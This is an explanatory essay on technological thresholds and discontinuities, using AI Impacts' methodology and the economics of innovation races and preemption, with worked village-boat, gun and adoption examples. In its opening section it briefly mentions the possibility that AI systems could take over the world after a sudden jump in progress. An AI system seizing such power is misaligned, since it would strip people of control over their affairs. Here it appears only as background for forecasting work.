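# How Competitive Effort Dampens Jumps in Value at Technological Thresholds

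## What counts as a jump in technology and a jump in value

A technological threshold is a level of performance at which a technology becomes far more useful than it was just below that level. For example, suppose each year's boats on an island can go a little farther than the last, and for a long time the extra range is worth only a few more fish. Then one year's boat can just reach the next island, and its owners gain timber, land and people to trade with. The boats improved no faster that year than in any other. Does the value people get from boats have to jump anyway, or does something, most obviously the cost of getting there, tend to smooth it out?

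The boat example comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The page was published in February 2018, during a dispute over whether artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would arrive suddenly. Suddenness mattered because a large jump could give one party a decisive lead over everyone else. Katja Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that a small group of people or AI systems might take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely. AI Impacts' reply to the boat example is that people who can see a valuable threshold ahead will spend more to reach it, until the spending offsets a large part of the gain.

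### Two claims

Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that smooth technical progress can produce a jump in value, as the boat seems to show. The second is that a jump in a technical measure need not produce a jump in value. The claims are compatible, but the evidence for them is different.

Aeroplanes come close to being a real version of the boat. The first ones flew a few hundred feet, and it took until 1919 for their range to grow to the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic in one hop. They had been getting faster the whole time, but none of that speed counted toward the record for crossing the ocean until a plane could cross it. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did, in about 16 hours, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, works out that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had somehow had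 the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. So the jump came from years of speed gains all arriving at once, when range crossed a line. (Strictly, what jumped was crossing speed, which is still a technical measure. Two men in a converted bomber were no substitute for a passenger liner, and the worth of an Atlantic crossing may have changed much less that year.)

The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, illustrates the other claim. It weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and as far as Grace could tell, it existed because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Its cargo holds apparently never filled, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cable. Ship size had jumped enormously, but it is hard to find any matching jump in what people got out of ships.

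AI Impacts lists the boat under "payoff thresholds", levels of a technical metric at which usefulness rises sharply. An earlier management paper, *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (Adner and Levinthal, 2001), had already built a formal version of the idea. Each buyer in its model has a "functionality threshold", the performance below which they will not take the product at any price. For example, a machinist drilling high-precision parts has no use for a loose drill press, however cheap it is. Each buyer also has a "net utility threshold", the most they will pay for a product that only just meets their functionality threshold.

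But buyers have different thresholds. The first customers for xerography were firms making master plates for offset printing, which could tolerate a crude and unreliable machine. Ordinary offices needed a much better one and bought later. With enough buyers like these, total value climbs in many small steps, even though the value to each buyer jumps at a threshold. For total value to jump, either many people's thresholds have to be at nearly the same level, or one threshold has to be worth more than most of the others combined. An island is an unusually clear case of a shared threshold, since it is the same distance away for everyone in the village, and most products have no equivalent.

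Adner and Levinthal also assume that once a product clears a buyer's threshold, each further improvement is worth less to that buyer than the one before. They point to personal computers, whose computing power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996 while the average price stayed around $2,000. Competition among manufacturers presumably helped hold that price down, so the price is imperfect evidence of how much buyers valued the extra power.

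### Measuring a jump

To say that something jumped, you need an idea of what it would have done otherwise. AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from the past trend, and measures the discontinuity's size by how many years early the advance arrived.

The worked example in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) goes like this. Five years ago some technology stood at 600 units, and it had been gaining two units a year. Now a new development takes it to 800. That is 200 units of progress, or 100 years' worth at the old rate. Five years really did go by, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general, for a trend that grows by a steady amount,

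size in years = (new level − last level) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the elapsed years when calculating the size of a jump, so if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once, the size is zero. The researchers call jumps of more than ten years "moderate" and those of more than a hundred "large".

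The George Washington Bridge is a real example of a jump in technology. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old pace.

The weak point of this measure is that someone has to judge the shape of the past trend. AI Impacts generally assumes growth by either a steady amount or a steady percentage per year, chosen by eye. The choice makes little difference for the 600-unit technology. If it had been growing by a third of a percent a year (two units at that level), the jump to 800 would be about 81 years instead of 95. The choice matters much more for the Great Eastern, which was around 400 years early when measured against steady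 or exponential growth in the Royal Navy's largest warships. Those warships had been growing along an increasingly steep curve, and AI Impacts finds that extending that curve reduces the figure to 11 or 13 years. AI Impacts therefore also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall outside any plausible continuation of it. It measures a jump only if there are at least two earlier data points.

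The formula fails when a measure first rises above zero. For example, there were no Xootr-brand scooters at all until somebody built the first one. Past progress per year had been zero, so the first scooter represents infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts handles such cases separately, because every measure that starts at zero and later rises has exactly one of them, and counting them would make discontinuities look common for an uninteresting reason.

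The boat is also a first step, since "visits to the next island" goes from zero to something. AI Impacts argues that if any such new thing is important, some broader measure with a longer history should jump too. In the village, that measure might be food or timber per household. People were getting both before any boat reached the island, so we can check whether either one jumps relative to its earlier trend.

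### Gross value, net value, cost-effectiveness and power

"Value" is also ambiguous. Gross value is what a technology is worth to its users, before costs. Net value is gross value minus the cost of developing and producing the technology. Cost-effectiveness is gross value divided by that cost. These can change quite differently in the same year, as made-up numbers for the village show. Each row is one boat, all amounts are in coins over the boat's life, and the cost includes the boat's share of the design work. The next island is 40 km away.

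| Boat | Range | Gross value | Cost | Net value | Gross value per coin spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 37 km | 110 | 92 | 18 | 1.20 |
| Year 2 | 38 km | 115 | 96 | 19 | 1.20 |
| Year 3 | 39 km | 120 | 100 | 20 | 1.20 |
| Year 4, if reaching 40 km is very costly | 40 km | 1,200 | 1,179 | 21 | 1.02 |
| Year 4, if it is less costly | 40 km | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.20 |

Range shows no discontinuity. Gross value had been rising by 5 coins a year and now rises by 1,080, which is 216 years of progress in one year, or a 215-year discontinuity. If the boat costs 1,179 coins, net value rises from 20 to 21, exactly on trend, and cost-effectiveness gets worse. If it costs 1,000, cost-effectiveness stays the same but net value rises from 20 to 200, a 179-year discontinuity. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same boat brought a jump in value, one because each coin buys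 about as much as before and the other because each boat leaves the villagers ten times better off.

Another measure of value is power over a rival. Suppose a second village also wants the island, but its boats can still travel only 39 km. That one-kilometre difference determines who holds the island, so the balance of power could shift a lot even in the very costly case, where net value barely changed. If both villages launch a 40 km boat in the same week, gross value rises tenfold for each, but the balance may not change at all.

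Kokotajlo gives a historical example of this in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The conquests also took about two hundred years, so they are better evidence that power can shift without a matching change in total output than that it can shift suddenly.

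Cost often goes unmeasured. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on a combined index of cybersecurity tests, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year bar, but years of progress measure how early an advance came, and seven months can be a big step in a field moving this fast. The number of serious software vulnerabilities found at 21 organisations also rose sharply, to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, so some of the increase may be due to spending. Output clearly jumped, but output per dollar may or may not have, because Epoch AI could not say how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

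### From features to value

Historical records rarely contain net value, so AI Impacts uses other measures and sorts them by how close they come to it. It calls a measure a "feature" if it is good to have but far from the whole point of the activity, such as the size of a ship or the intensity of a light. A "performance proxy" roughly captures the point of the activity, such as the effectiveness of a syphilis treatment. A "value proxy" approximates overall value, including costs, such as the real price of books or the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

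The cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton so that people can spin the fibre, may have jumped less in value than in technical performance. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* uses pounds of cotton ginned per person per day as a proxy for performance, and on that measure Whitney's 1793 gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. But that measure leaves out the price of the machine, the animals or water power that replaced some of the people, the injuries, and the quality of the fibre, which Whitney's gin damaged. Planters presumably cared about something closer to the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. The researchers doubt that the gin was a large discontinuity in that cost, though it may have been a moderate one.

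With no price series for the cotton gin, its value had to be inferred from how people behaved. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, which suggests a real advantage. But some producers were still using the old foot-powered gin sixty years later, and American cotton production seems to have grown about as fast just before 1793 as just after. This is reasonable evidence against a huge jump in value, but it could easily fail to show a moderate one.

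Books have an actual price series, but it is also inconclusive. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the real price of books dropped steeply after the printing press, but the longer trend is too ambiguous to say whether this was a substantial discontinuity. Grace notes a similarly large drop not long before, supposedly from paper replacing parchment. Counting books avoids the problem with prices but ignores differences in quality. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a 2026 summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that average quality has fallen since language models arrived, and more so in categories where the number of new titles grew faster.

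The term "value proxy" is also loose. Grace describes these measures as roughly tracking net value, but the price per book and the cost-effectiveness of explosives are both ratios. In the village, the ratio stayed at 1.20 while net value went up tenfold. A smooth value proxy therefore rules out a sudden jump in value for money, but people may still be getting far more out of the technology than the year before if they are also spending far more on it.

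## How spending toward a valuable threshold offsets the gain

AI Impacts explains the argument with an imaginary gun. Suppose guns can shoot bullets at 100 metres per second. Faster bullets are only slightly more useful, except that for some reason a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 m/s. Anyone who can make such a gun can charge about a hundred times more for it. Gun makers will therefore put effort into developing one, up to the point where it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce as an ordinary gun. If they succeed, bullet speed may jump a long way. But making guns won't be much more profitable than before, and buyers will pay far more for the improved gun.

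### A ledger for the gun

To see who gains what, suppose an ordinary gun costs 9 coins to make, sells for 10 and is worth 12 to its buyer. For the fast gun, all three numbers are a hundred times as large.

| | One ordinary gun | 100 ordinary guns | One fast gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet speed | 100 m/s | 100 m/s | 500 m/s |
| Worth to the buyer | 12 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Price | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
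| Cost to the maker | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| Buyer's gain | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Maker's gain | 1 | 100 | 100 |

An army with 1,000 coins could previously buy 100 ordinary guns, and can now buy one fast gun. It comes out 200 coins ahead either way, assuming it has enough soldiers for a hundred guns to be worth a hundred times as much as one. A maker with 900 coins to invest earns 100 coins from either kind of gun. Only the record for bullet speed has jumped. If it had been rising by 2 m/s a year, the extra 400 m/s is 200 years of progress.

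With the same numbers, makers would stop spending at about a hundred times the old cost, because beyond that they would earn more from ordinary guns. If the fast gun cost 950 coins, a maker would earn 50 coins on it, but could have earned about 105 by spending the 950 coins on ordinary guns.

A hunter who wants only one gun gains 200 coins instead of 2, and the maker gains 100 on that sale instead of 1. For both gains to stay at their old levels, the fast gun would have to cost 1,197 coins to make and sell for 1,198, a 133-fold rise in cost. Makers would spend that much only if they had no better use for the money. Taken literally, then, AI Impacts' example keeps value for money constant, but it keeps net value constant only for people who spend the same total on guns as before.

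As with the boats, the cost includes design work. Suppose a fast gun takes 100 coins of metal and labour, and makers expect to sell a thousand of them. They would be willing to spend up to 800,000 coins on the design, or 800 per gun. If they sell two thousand guns instead, the second thousand cost only 100 coins each, because the design is already paid for, and somebody gains a lot from those. The offset covers only the sales that makers expected when they decided how much to spend.

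The example also doesn't explain why the first fast gun should cost anywhere near what it is worth. Makers may be willing to spend 900 coins on one, but if they can make it for 90, they will spend 90 and somebody will enjoy an enormous gain.

### Why new projects are rarely bargains

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, had already suggested an answer. Possible projects have different costs and payoffs, and in this model they all get a little cheaper every year. If a project is a great deal this year, it was probably already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. The remaining projects are therefore all about equally good deals. On this model, a new technology can suddenly be very good, but only if it is also very expensive.

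The first fast gun should rarely cost as little as 90 coins, because it could presumably have been made for 100 coins a year earlier and for 800 coins some time before that, and it would have been well worth making at either price.

It is easy to work out how good a deal a new project can be. Say people review a project at regular intervals, and its cost falls by a fraction g between one review and the next. The project is worth V, which stays the same, and they start it at the first review where V is greater than the cost C. At the review before that, the cost was C/(1 − g), and they didn't start. So V was no greater than that earlier cost:

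V ≤ C/(1 − g), and therefore V/C ≤ 1/(1 − g).

If costs fall by 10% between reviews, a new project can be worth at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11 times what it costs. (The project has to have been too expensive at some earlier review. If it was already worth doing the first time anyone considered it, there is no limit.)

For example, suppose a fast gun worth 1,200 coins would cost 5,000 coins to make today, and the cost falls by 10% a year.

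| Years from now | Cost | Value ÷ cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,271 | 0.94 | −71 |
| 14 | 1,144 | 1.05 | 56 |
| 15 | 1,029 | 1.17 | 171 |
| 17 | 834 | 1.44 | 366 |
| 21 | 547 | 2.19 | 653 |

Makers start in year 14. Gross value per gun rises immediately to 1,200 coins, but net value is only 56 coins and takes another seven years of falling costs to pass 600. The net gain therefore grows only about as fast as costs fall.

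The bound on V/C doesn't depend on the size of V. Whether a project is worth 1,200 coins or 12 million, its value can be at most 1.11 times its cost when it starts. Gross value can therefore jump by any amount, as long as the cost is nearly as large. Cost-effectiveness should be smoother, because the argument limits V/C directly.

Its prediction about net value is weaker. Rearranging the bound gives V − C ≤ gV, so with g at 10%, at most a tenth of the gross value can be net value at the start. For the fast gun, that could be as much as 120 coins, far less than 1,200. But an ordinary gun produces only 3 coins of net value (2 for the buyer and 1 for the maker), so net value could still jump fortyfold. If a threshold is valuable enough, even a small percentage of its value can make a big difference to people's lives.

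### How fast costs fall

The bound is tight only if costs fall slowly between reviews. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that the costs of 53 technologies tend to fall exponentially, at rates that differ a lot. Solar module costs have fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, so with yearly reviews the 1.11 figure applies to a new use for solar modules if they make up most of its cost. Coal prices have shown no long-run trend over 150 years, so waiting for cheaper coal would not make a project worthwhile.

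Farmer and Lafond also model costs as wandering randomly around their trend. The bound depends on how much the cost fell just before the project started, which could be much more than average. If the cost fell 40% that year, a new project could be worth up to 1.67 times its cost.

AI is an extreme case. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a language model to reach a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of about five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. If someone reviewed a possible use of AI once a year, and running the model was the main cost, that use could be worth up to five to ten times its cost by the time they started. With monthly reviews, it could be worth at most about 1.14 to 1.21 times its cost. When costs fall this fast, whether new projects are bargains depends heavily on how often people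 review them.

The rate also varied with the level of performance. On a test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. This is compatible with the gun example, where the best version is much better and also much more expensive. But these figures are the costs of running tests, and they don't measure how much the answers were worth.

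### What the argument assumes

The gun example and the falling-costs model need slightly different things to be true.

| Assumption | Gun example | Falling-costs model |
|---|---|---|
| People foresee the threshold | Makers know that 500 m/s is valuable before they can reach it | People know what the project would be worth while it is still too expensive |
| Effort can buy progress | Spending more gets makers to 500 m/s | Not required, since costs could fall for unrelated reasons, but they have to fall in small steps |
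| Someone acts as soon as acting pays | Makers don't wait for the fast gun to become cheap | Someone starts at the first review where value exceeds cost |
| Price or cost can rise to meet value | Makers can charge a hundred times more, and have something costly to spend the money on | Whoever decides whether to start gets most of the value, and the cost begins above it |

We can use the bound to estimate roughly how much each assumption matters. If people's estimate of V rises by a fraction h between reviews, the maximum becomes (1 + h)/(1 − g). For h of 5% and g of 10%, that is about 1.17, only slightly more than the 1.11 it would be if h were zero. But if nobody noticed the threshold until this year, both h and the bargain could be enormous.

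Delay also raises the limit on how much a project can be worth relative to its cost. AI Impacts, in a post on patterns in major technological advances, attributes a ten-year delay in developing penicillin largely to scepticism and disagreement about its properties. If a project's costs fall by 10% a year and people start ten years late, it could be worth 3.2 times its cost instead of 1.11. A lone owner might delay on purpose because the project will be cheaper next year, so the assumption that people start without delay depends on there being rivals.

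Suppose an inventor would receive only a tenth of an invention's value to society. The inventor won't start until the cost is below that tenth, and by then the invention is worth more than ten times its cost.

There is some evidence that effort goes where the payoff is. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied the spread of a new type of maize seed across the United States. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each area, and some areas got them much later than others. Griliches attributed the delays to differences in how profitable each area was for seed producers to enter, which depended on market density and the cost of innovation and marketing. The major innovation happened in Connecticut, but commercial production began in the heart of the Corn Belt, which had the most customers. This shows that producers entered the best markets first. They may still have reached each market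 some years after it became worthwhile, in which case early customers could have got a bargain.

Estimates of how much drug development responds to market size vary a lot. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the US population and found that a 1% larger potential market for a type of drug led to 4 to 6% more new drugs. That count includes generics, which are copies of existing drugs. A later paper, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, counted only drugs with new active ingredients, worldwide, and found that a 10% larger market led to just 2.5% more of them.

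The lower estimate is ambiguous. Companies may not spend much more when the market grows, so whoever has a drug to sell does very well, which would count against the argument. Or they may spend a lot more and get few extra drugs for it, in which case the extra spending is using up the gain, which would support the argument. A count of new drugs can't distinguish the two because it doesn't include what companies spent.

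### Paying with other features

Makers can also set a record by sacrificing other qualities. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, could shoot about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record Grace knows of was around one mile. But its shells carried a small payload, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. She suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building until Germany wanted to damage Parisian morale. If so, the altitude record jumped because Germany became willing to accept a gun that was poor in other respects.

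This seems to be common. According to AI Impacts, the first version of a major new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient. Its explanation is that engineers who want to reach a milestone optimise for what it requires and neglect everything else. Someone modifying a bomber to cross an ocean, for instance, gives up its ability to carry bombs for more range.

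These cases fit the prediction that new technologies are rarely bargains, but not quite for the reason the falling-costs model gives, which is that people wait until a project is worth its cost. Many of these first versions were probably not worth their cost as practical tools, but people built them anyway to win a race or to show that something was possible. AI Impacts cautions that the examples mostly came from a search for discontinuities, and gives about a 50% chance that at least one of its four proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

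### Another reason progress might be smooth

AI Impacts calls its argument theoretical and says it does not know how well supported the argument is. The only support it mentions is the nuclear bomb, which Grace had already decided was a poor fit for the falling-costs model.

Grace also gives a different explanation for smooth progress. When people care about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it, and there may be many small improvements to find. Progress would then be smooth without any spending to offset a large gain, because no large gain would become available all at once.

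*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes early guns as worse than crossbows. The arquebus, an early long gun, was easier to use and more damaging than a crossbow but slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later. Each invention appeared fairly quickly, but overall progress was roughly continuous. Real guns don't seem to have become a hundred times more useful at any single speed.

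The two explanations differ on how effort affects technical measures. In AI Impacts' example, the prospect of a big payoff makes people spend heavily on bullet speed, and bullet speed jumps. In the LessWrong essay, jumps are more likely when few people are working on something, because a small group can then make several breakthroughs in a row before anyone else catches up. The essay's example is the Wright brothers, who worked on flight when hardly anyone else did. Grace's 2020 review of historical trends lists as an open question whether discontinuities are less common in the things people are trying hardest to improve.

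Both explanations predict smooth cost-effectiveness, so observing it doesn't show which is right. Cases where performance jumped would help distinguish them. If spending offsets the gain, the cost should have jumped at about the same time. If progress is smooth only because there are many small improvements to find, there is no particular reason to expect a technology that does jump to be expensive.

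## How a race to be first brings the date forward

The falling-costs model depends on rivals to stop a lone owner from waiting. A simple example shows how much difference they can make.

Suppose an invention would cost 1,000 coins to develop today, and the cost falls continuously at 10% a year. Once developed, it earns its owner 5 coins a year forever. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth 100 coins on the day it starts. Only one firm can own the invention, perhaps because the first to develop it gets a permanent patent.

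If many firms can develop the technology, one of them will do so when the cost reaches 100 coins, after about 23 years. A firm that developed it earlier would lose money. If all the firms planned to develop it later, one of them could do so slightly before the others and still make a profit.

Now suppose a single firm holds the right to develop the invention and can take its time. Waiting another year costs it about 5 coins of income. But waiting also saves it about 15% of the development cost: 10% because the cost falls, and 5% because the firm earns interest on the money in the meantime. It should stop waiting when the two are equal:

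5 = (0.10 + 0.05) × cost, so cost = 33.3 coins.

That takes about 34 years. In general, if costs fall at a rate g and the interest rate is r, a lone owner waits until the value is 1 + g/r times the cost. Here that multiple is 1 + 0.10/0.05 = 3.

| Years from now | Cost | Value ÷ cost | Net value on that date | Net value in today's coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 82 | 1.2 | 18 | 5.1 |
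| 30 | 50 | 2.0 | 50 | 11.2 |
| 34 | 33 | 3.0 | 67 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 18 | 5.5 | 82 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 7 | 14.8 | 93 | 7.7 |

(The last column is the amount that would grow into the net value if someone invested it today at 5%.)

Gross value rises by the same amount with or without a race. But the lone owner's invention is worth three times its cost when it arrives, while the racers' invention is worth exactly its cost. Competition removes the threefold jump in cost-effectiveness by bringing the date forward 11 years. Economists would call the owner's 12.2 coins a rent, the gain left to the winner of a valuable position after ordinary costs. Losing that gain through spending or haste is called rent dissipation.

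The faster costs fall, the more surplus a race can eliminate. If the cost halved every year, a lone owner would wait until the invention was worth about 15 times its cost. A race would eliminate all of the surplus over cost, even though it would bring the invention forward by only about four years.

### Barzel's version

The economist Yoram Barzel made this argument in 1968, in *Optimal Timing of Innovations*, with a slightly different setup. As Abramowicz explains in *Patent Auctions*, Barzel kept the cost of the innovation constant and let demand for it grow.

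Suppose an invention always costs 1,000 coins to develop, and the yearly income it could earn grows by 2% a year. At 5% interest, an income that starts at 30 coins a year and grows at this rate is worth 30/(0.05 − 0.02) = 1,000 coins, so racers will develop the invention once it could earn 30 coins a year. A lone owner would wait about 26 years longer, until it could earn 50 coins a year, which is the interest on 1,000 coins. By then the invention is worth 1.67 times its cost. The gain from waiting now comes from growing demand instead of falling costs, but rivals still compete it away.

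Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, compares Barzel's problem to fisheries and oil pools, where people use up the resource too quickly if whoever gets there first keeps it. Barzel suggested in a footnote that the government could grant or auction the exclusive right to develop an innovation before anyone had spent money on it, so that the holder could wait for the best time to develop it.

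The owner's best date may not be the best date for society. Barzel assumed that the innovator captures all of the innovation's value to society, which he acknowledged was a strong assumption. In the falling-costs example, suppose the invention is worth 300 coins to society, of which the innovator gets 100. The best date for society is when the cost has fallen to a third of 300, or 100 coins, which is also when racers would act. If the invention is worth more than 300 coins to society and the innovator still gets 100, even racers start too late.

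Abramowicz thinks that inventions generally have large benefits that patent holders can't capture. If so, a lone owner's delay often harms everyone else, and racing may be an improvement.

### When the second firm can adopt too

In many industries, being first doesn't shut out a rival forever, because the rival can buy the same machine a few years later. Reinganum modelled this in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), using two firms and a new technology that lowers production costs.

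Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, sets out the details. Each firm earns π₀ a year with the old technology. If only one firm has adopted the new technology, it earns π_L and its rival earns π_F. Once both have adopted, each earns π₂. The model assumes that

π_L > π₂ > π₀ > π_F > 0, and π_L − π₀ > π₂ − π_F.

Adopting takes profit away from the rival, and adopting first adds more to a firm's yearly profit than adopting second. The cost of adopting falls over time, but more and more slowly. Both firms choose their dates at the start and can't change them.

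One firm adopts early and the other late, and the early one earns more. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, found that identical firms still adopt one after another when there are more than two, even as the number goes to infinity.

Fixing the dates in advance is an odd assumption, because it is equivalent to assuming that neither firm ever finds out what the other has done. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) let the firms watch each other and respond. A firm can then preempt its rival, which means acting earlier than it otherwise would to keep the rival from acting first.

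The earlier example can show the difference if we assume, for simplicity, that a firm's profit before it adopts the technology doesn't depend on what its rivals have done. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) makes the same assumption. The technology still costs 1,000 coins today, and the cost falls at 10% a year. A firm earns an extra 5 coins a year if it is the only one with the technology, and an extra 2 if both firms have it.

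The second firm has nobody left to race, so it can wait like a lone owner. It adopts in year 43, when the cost is 13.3 coins (2 = 0.15 × cost). If the dates are fixed in advance, the first firm adopts in year 34. Going first is then worth 5.2 in today's coins, and going second is worth 3.1.

If the firms can respond to each other, the second firm would rather adopt in year 33 and go first. But then its rival would rather adopt in year 32. This continues back to about year 28, when the technology still costs 59 coins and going first is worth 3.1, the same as going second. Before then, both firms would prefer to go second. In Fudenberg and Tirole's solution, each firm has an even chance of going first.

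| | First adoption | Value ÷ cost for first firm | First firm's gain, in today's coins | Second adoption | Second firm's gain, in today's coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone owner | Year 34 | 3.0 | 12.2 | None | None |
| Two firms, dates fixed in advance | Year 34 | 1.9 | 5.2 | Year 43 | 3.1 |
| Two firms that can respond | Year 28 | 1.2 | 3.1 | Year 43 | 3.1 |
| Race for an exclusive right | Year 23 | 1.0 | 0 | None | 0 |

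The threat of preemption makes the two firms' payoffs equal but not zero. The second firm can always wait until the technology is cheap, so neither firm will pay so much to go first that it would do better going second. In Barzel's race, the loser gets nothing, so the winner's gain falls to zero.

When the second firm adopts in year 43, the technology is still worth three times what it costs. Competition smooths the jump in value much more at the first adoption than at the last.

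### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that payoffs need not be equal when there are more than two firms. After the first firm adopts, the others still compete with each other, and they might adopt early one by one or wait and adopt together. The value of going first depends on which happens, and a firm that expects a bad outcome may decide not to go first even if the current leader is doing very well.

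Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's simplification avoids this problem. It leaves only one possible outcome at each stage, and payoffs are equal again for any number of firms.

They also found that firms may adopt at the same moment even though each would prefer to have fewer competitors. Suppose the technology earns a firm 5 coins a year if it is the only adopter, 4.5 if there are two and 1 if there are three. Going second is much better than going third, so the race for second place brings the second adoption forward to about year 28. A firm that wanted the technology to itself would have to adopt even earlier and pay more, for only an extra half a coin a year. No firm wants to do that, so two firms adopt together in year 28, and the third waits until year 50.

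Because two firms start using the technology at once, the jump in gross value is larger, but neither firm gains a lead over the other.

### Reasons firms may hold back

Preemption is much weaker if going first gives only a short lead. Suppose two firms each earn 10 coins a year before either adopts. If only one adopts, it earns 16 and its rival earns 7. If both adopt, each earns 11. Costs and interest are the same as before.

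The best time to go first would be year 32, but the rival would follow in year 36. After four good years, the leader would be earning only 1 coin a year more than before. If it waited until after year 36 to adopt, the rival would follow immediately and there would be no lead at all. These are the two firms' options, with all future profits in today's coins:

| | Total for each firm |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever adopts | 200 |
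| One firm goes first in year 32 | 199.7 for the first, 196.7 for the second |
| Both race, and one adopts in year 23 | 189.6 |
| Both wait until year 50 | 201.1 |

If each firm expects the other to wait until year 50, it has no reason to adopt sooner. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that firms can adopt late together in this way when the gain from preemption is small enough. The race is also still possible, and it would leave both firms worse off than if the technology had never existed. If they do wait, each pays 6.7 coins for extra profits worth 20, so each still gets about three times what it pays, even with a competitor.

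Firms also have less reason to race if going second is better. In *Better Late than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) model a product that improves the longer a firm develops it. One firm may enter early with a basic version while the other keeps working and later sells a better one. The later firm earns more, so neither firm competes to go first, and the early firm can choose the date it prefers. In their example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality. The two firms can then sell to different customers without cutting prices as much.

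That result is weaker than it first appeared. Hoppe reports later work with Lehmann-Grube on a similar model, which found that firms always race to go first if quality improves at no cost. Going second is better only if the research needed to improve the product is expensive enough. Hoppe also describes a different advantage of going second, which is learning from the first firm whether the technology works. If it seems likely enough to fail, each firm would rather let the other try it first.

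Even a small doubt about whether a rival can adopt first can delay a race. In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) supposes that some firms are "imitators", which can copy a new technology but can't be the first to adopt it. If a firm doesn't adopt when expected, its rival starts to suspect it is an imitator. The rival doesn't need to hurry against an imitator, so it can wait for lower costs. Knowing this, firms that could go first have a reason to hold back and look like imitators.

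Hendricks gives a formula for how long they hold back, in a case where the payoffs from going first and second both rise steadily with time. Let a be how fast the payoff from going first rises, b how fast the payoff from going second rises, and q the chance that a firm is an imitator. The firms are certain to wait for

q^((a − b)/a)

of the time between the ordinary preemption date and the date when going first pays best. If q is 1% and b is 80% of a, that is about 40% of the time. If b is zero, it is only 1%. As q goes to zero, the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's race, so their result is a reasonable approximation only if firms are very sure of each other's abilities.

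Hendricks cites as support an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey in which pairs of people played the centipede game. The two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. In theory, the first player should stop immediately, because each player expects the other to stop at the next turn. The first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. The results fit well with the idea that players believed there was a small chance their opponent was an altruist. The experiment is evidence that people don't always preempt when theory predicts they will, although a laboratory game is quite different from a firm deciding whether to build a factory.

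Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler mention another limit, from work by Mills. If firms have to invest in separate steps, even threatening to enter costs money, so firms make such threats less readily and the leader can keep almost as much profit as a monopolist would.

### How price competition changes the result

Preemption reduces profits most when the firm that falls behind earns nothing. This can happen when two firms sell the same product and keep undercutting each other, because the one with lower costs can take all the customers. Riordan and Salant (1994), in *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, studied this kind of price competition with a technology that keeps improving. They found that one firm makes every adoption but its total discounted profit is zero, because repeatedly upgrading early enough to stay ahead of its rival uses up everything it earns from being ahead.

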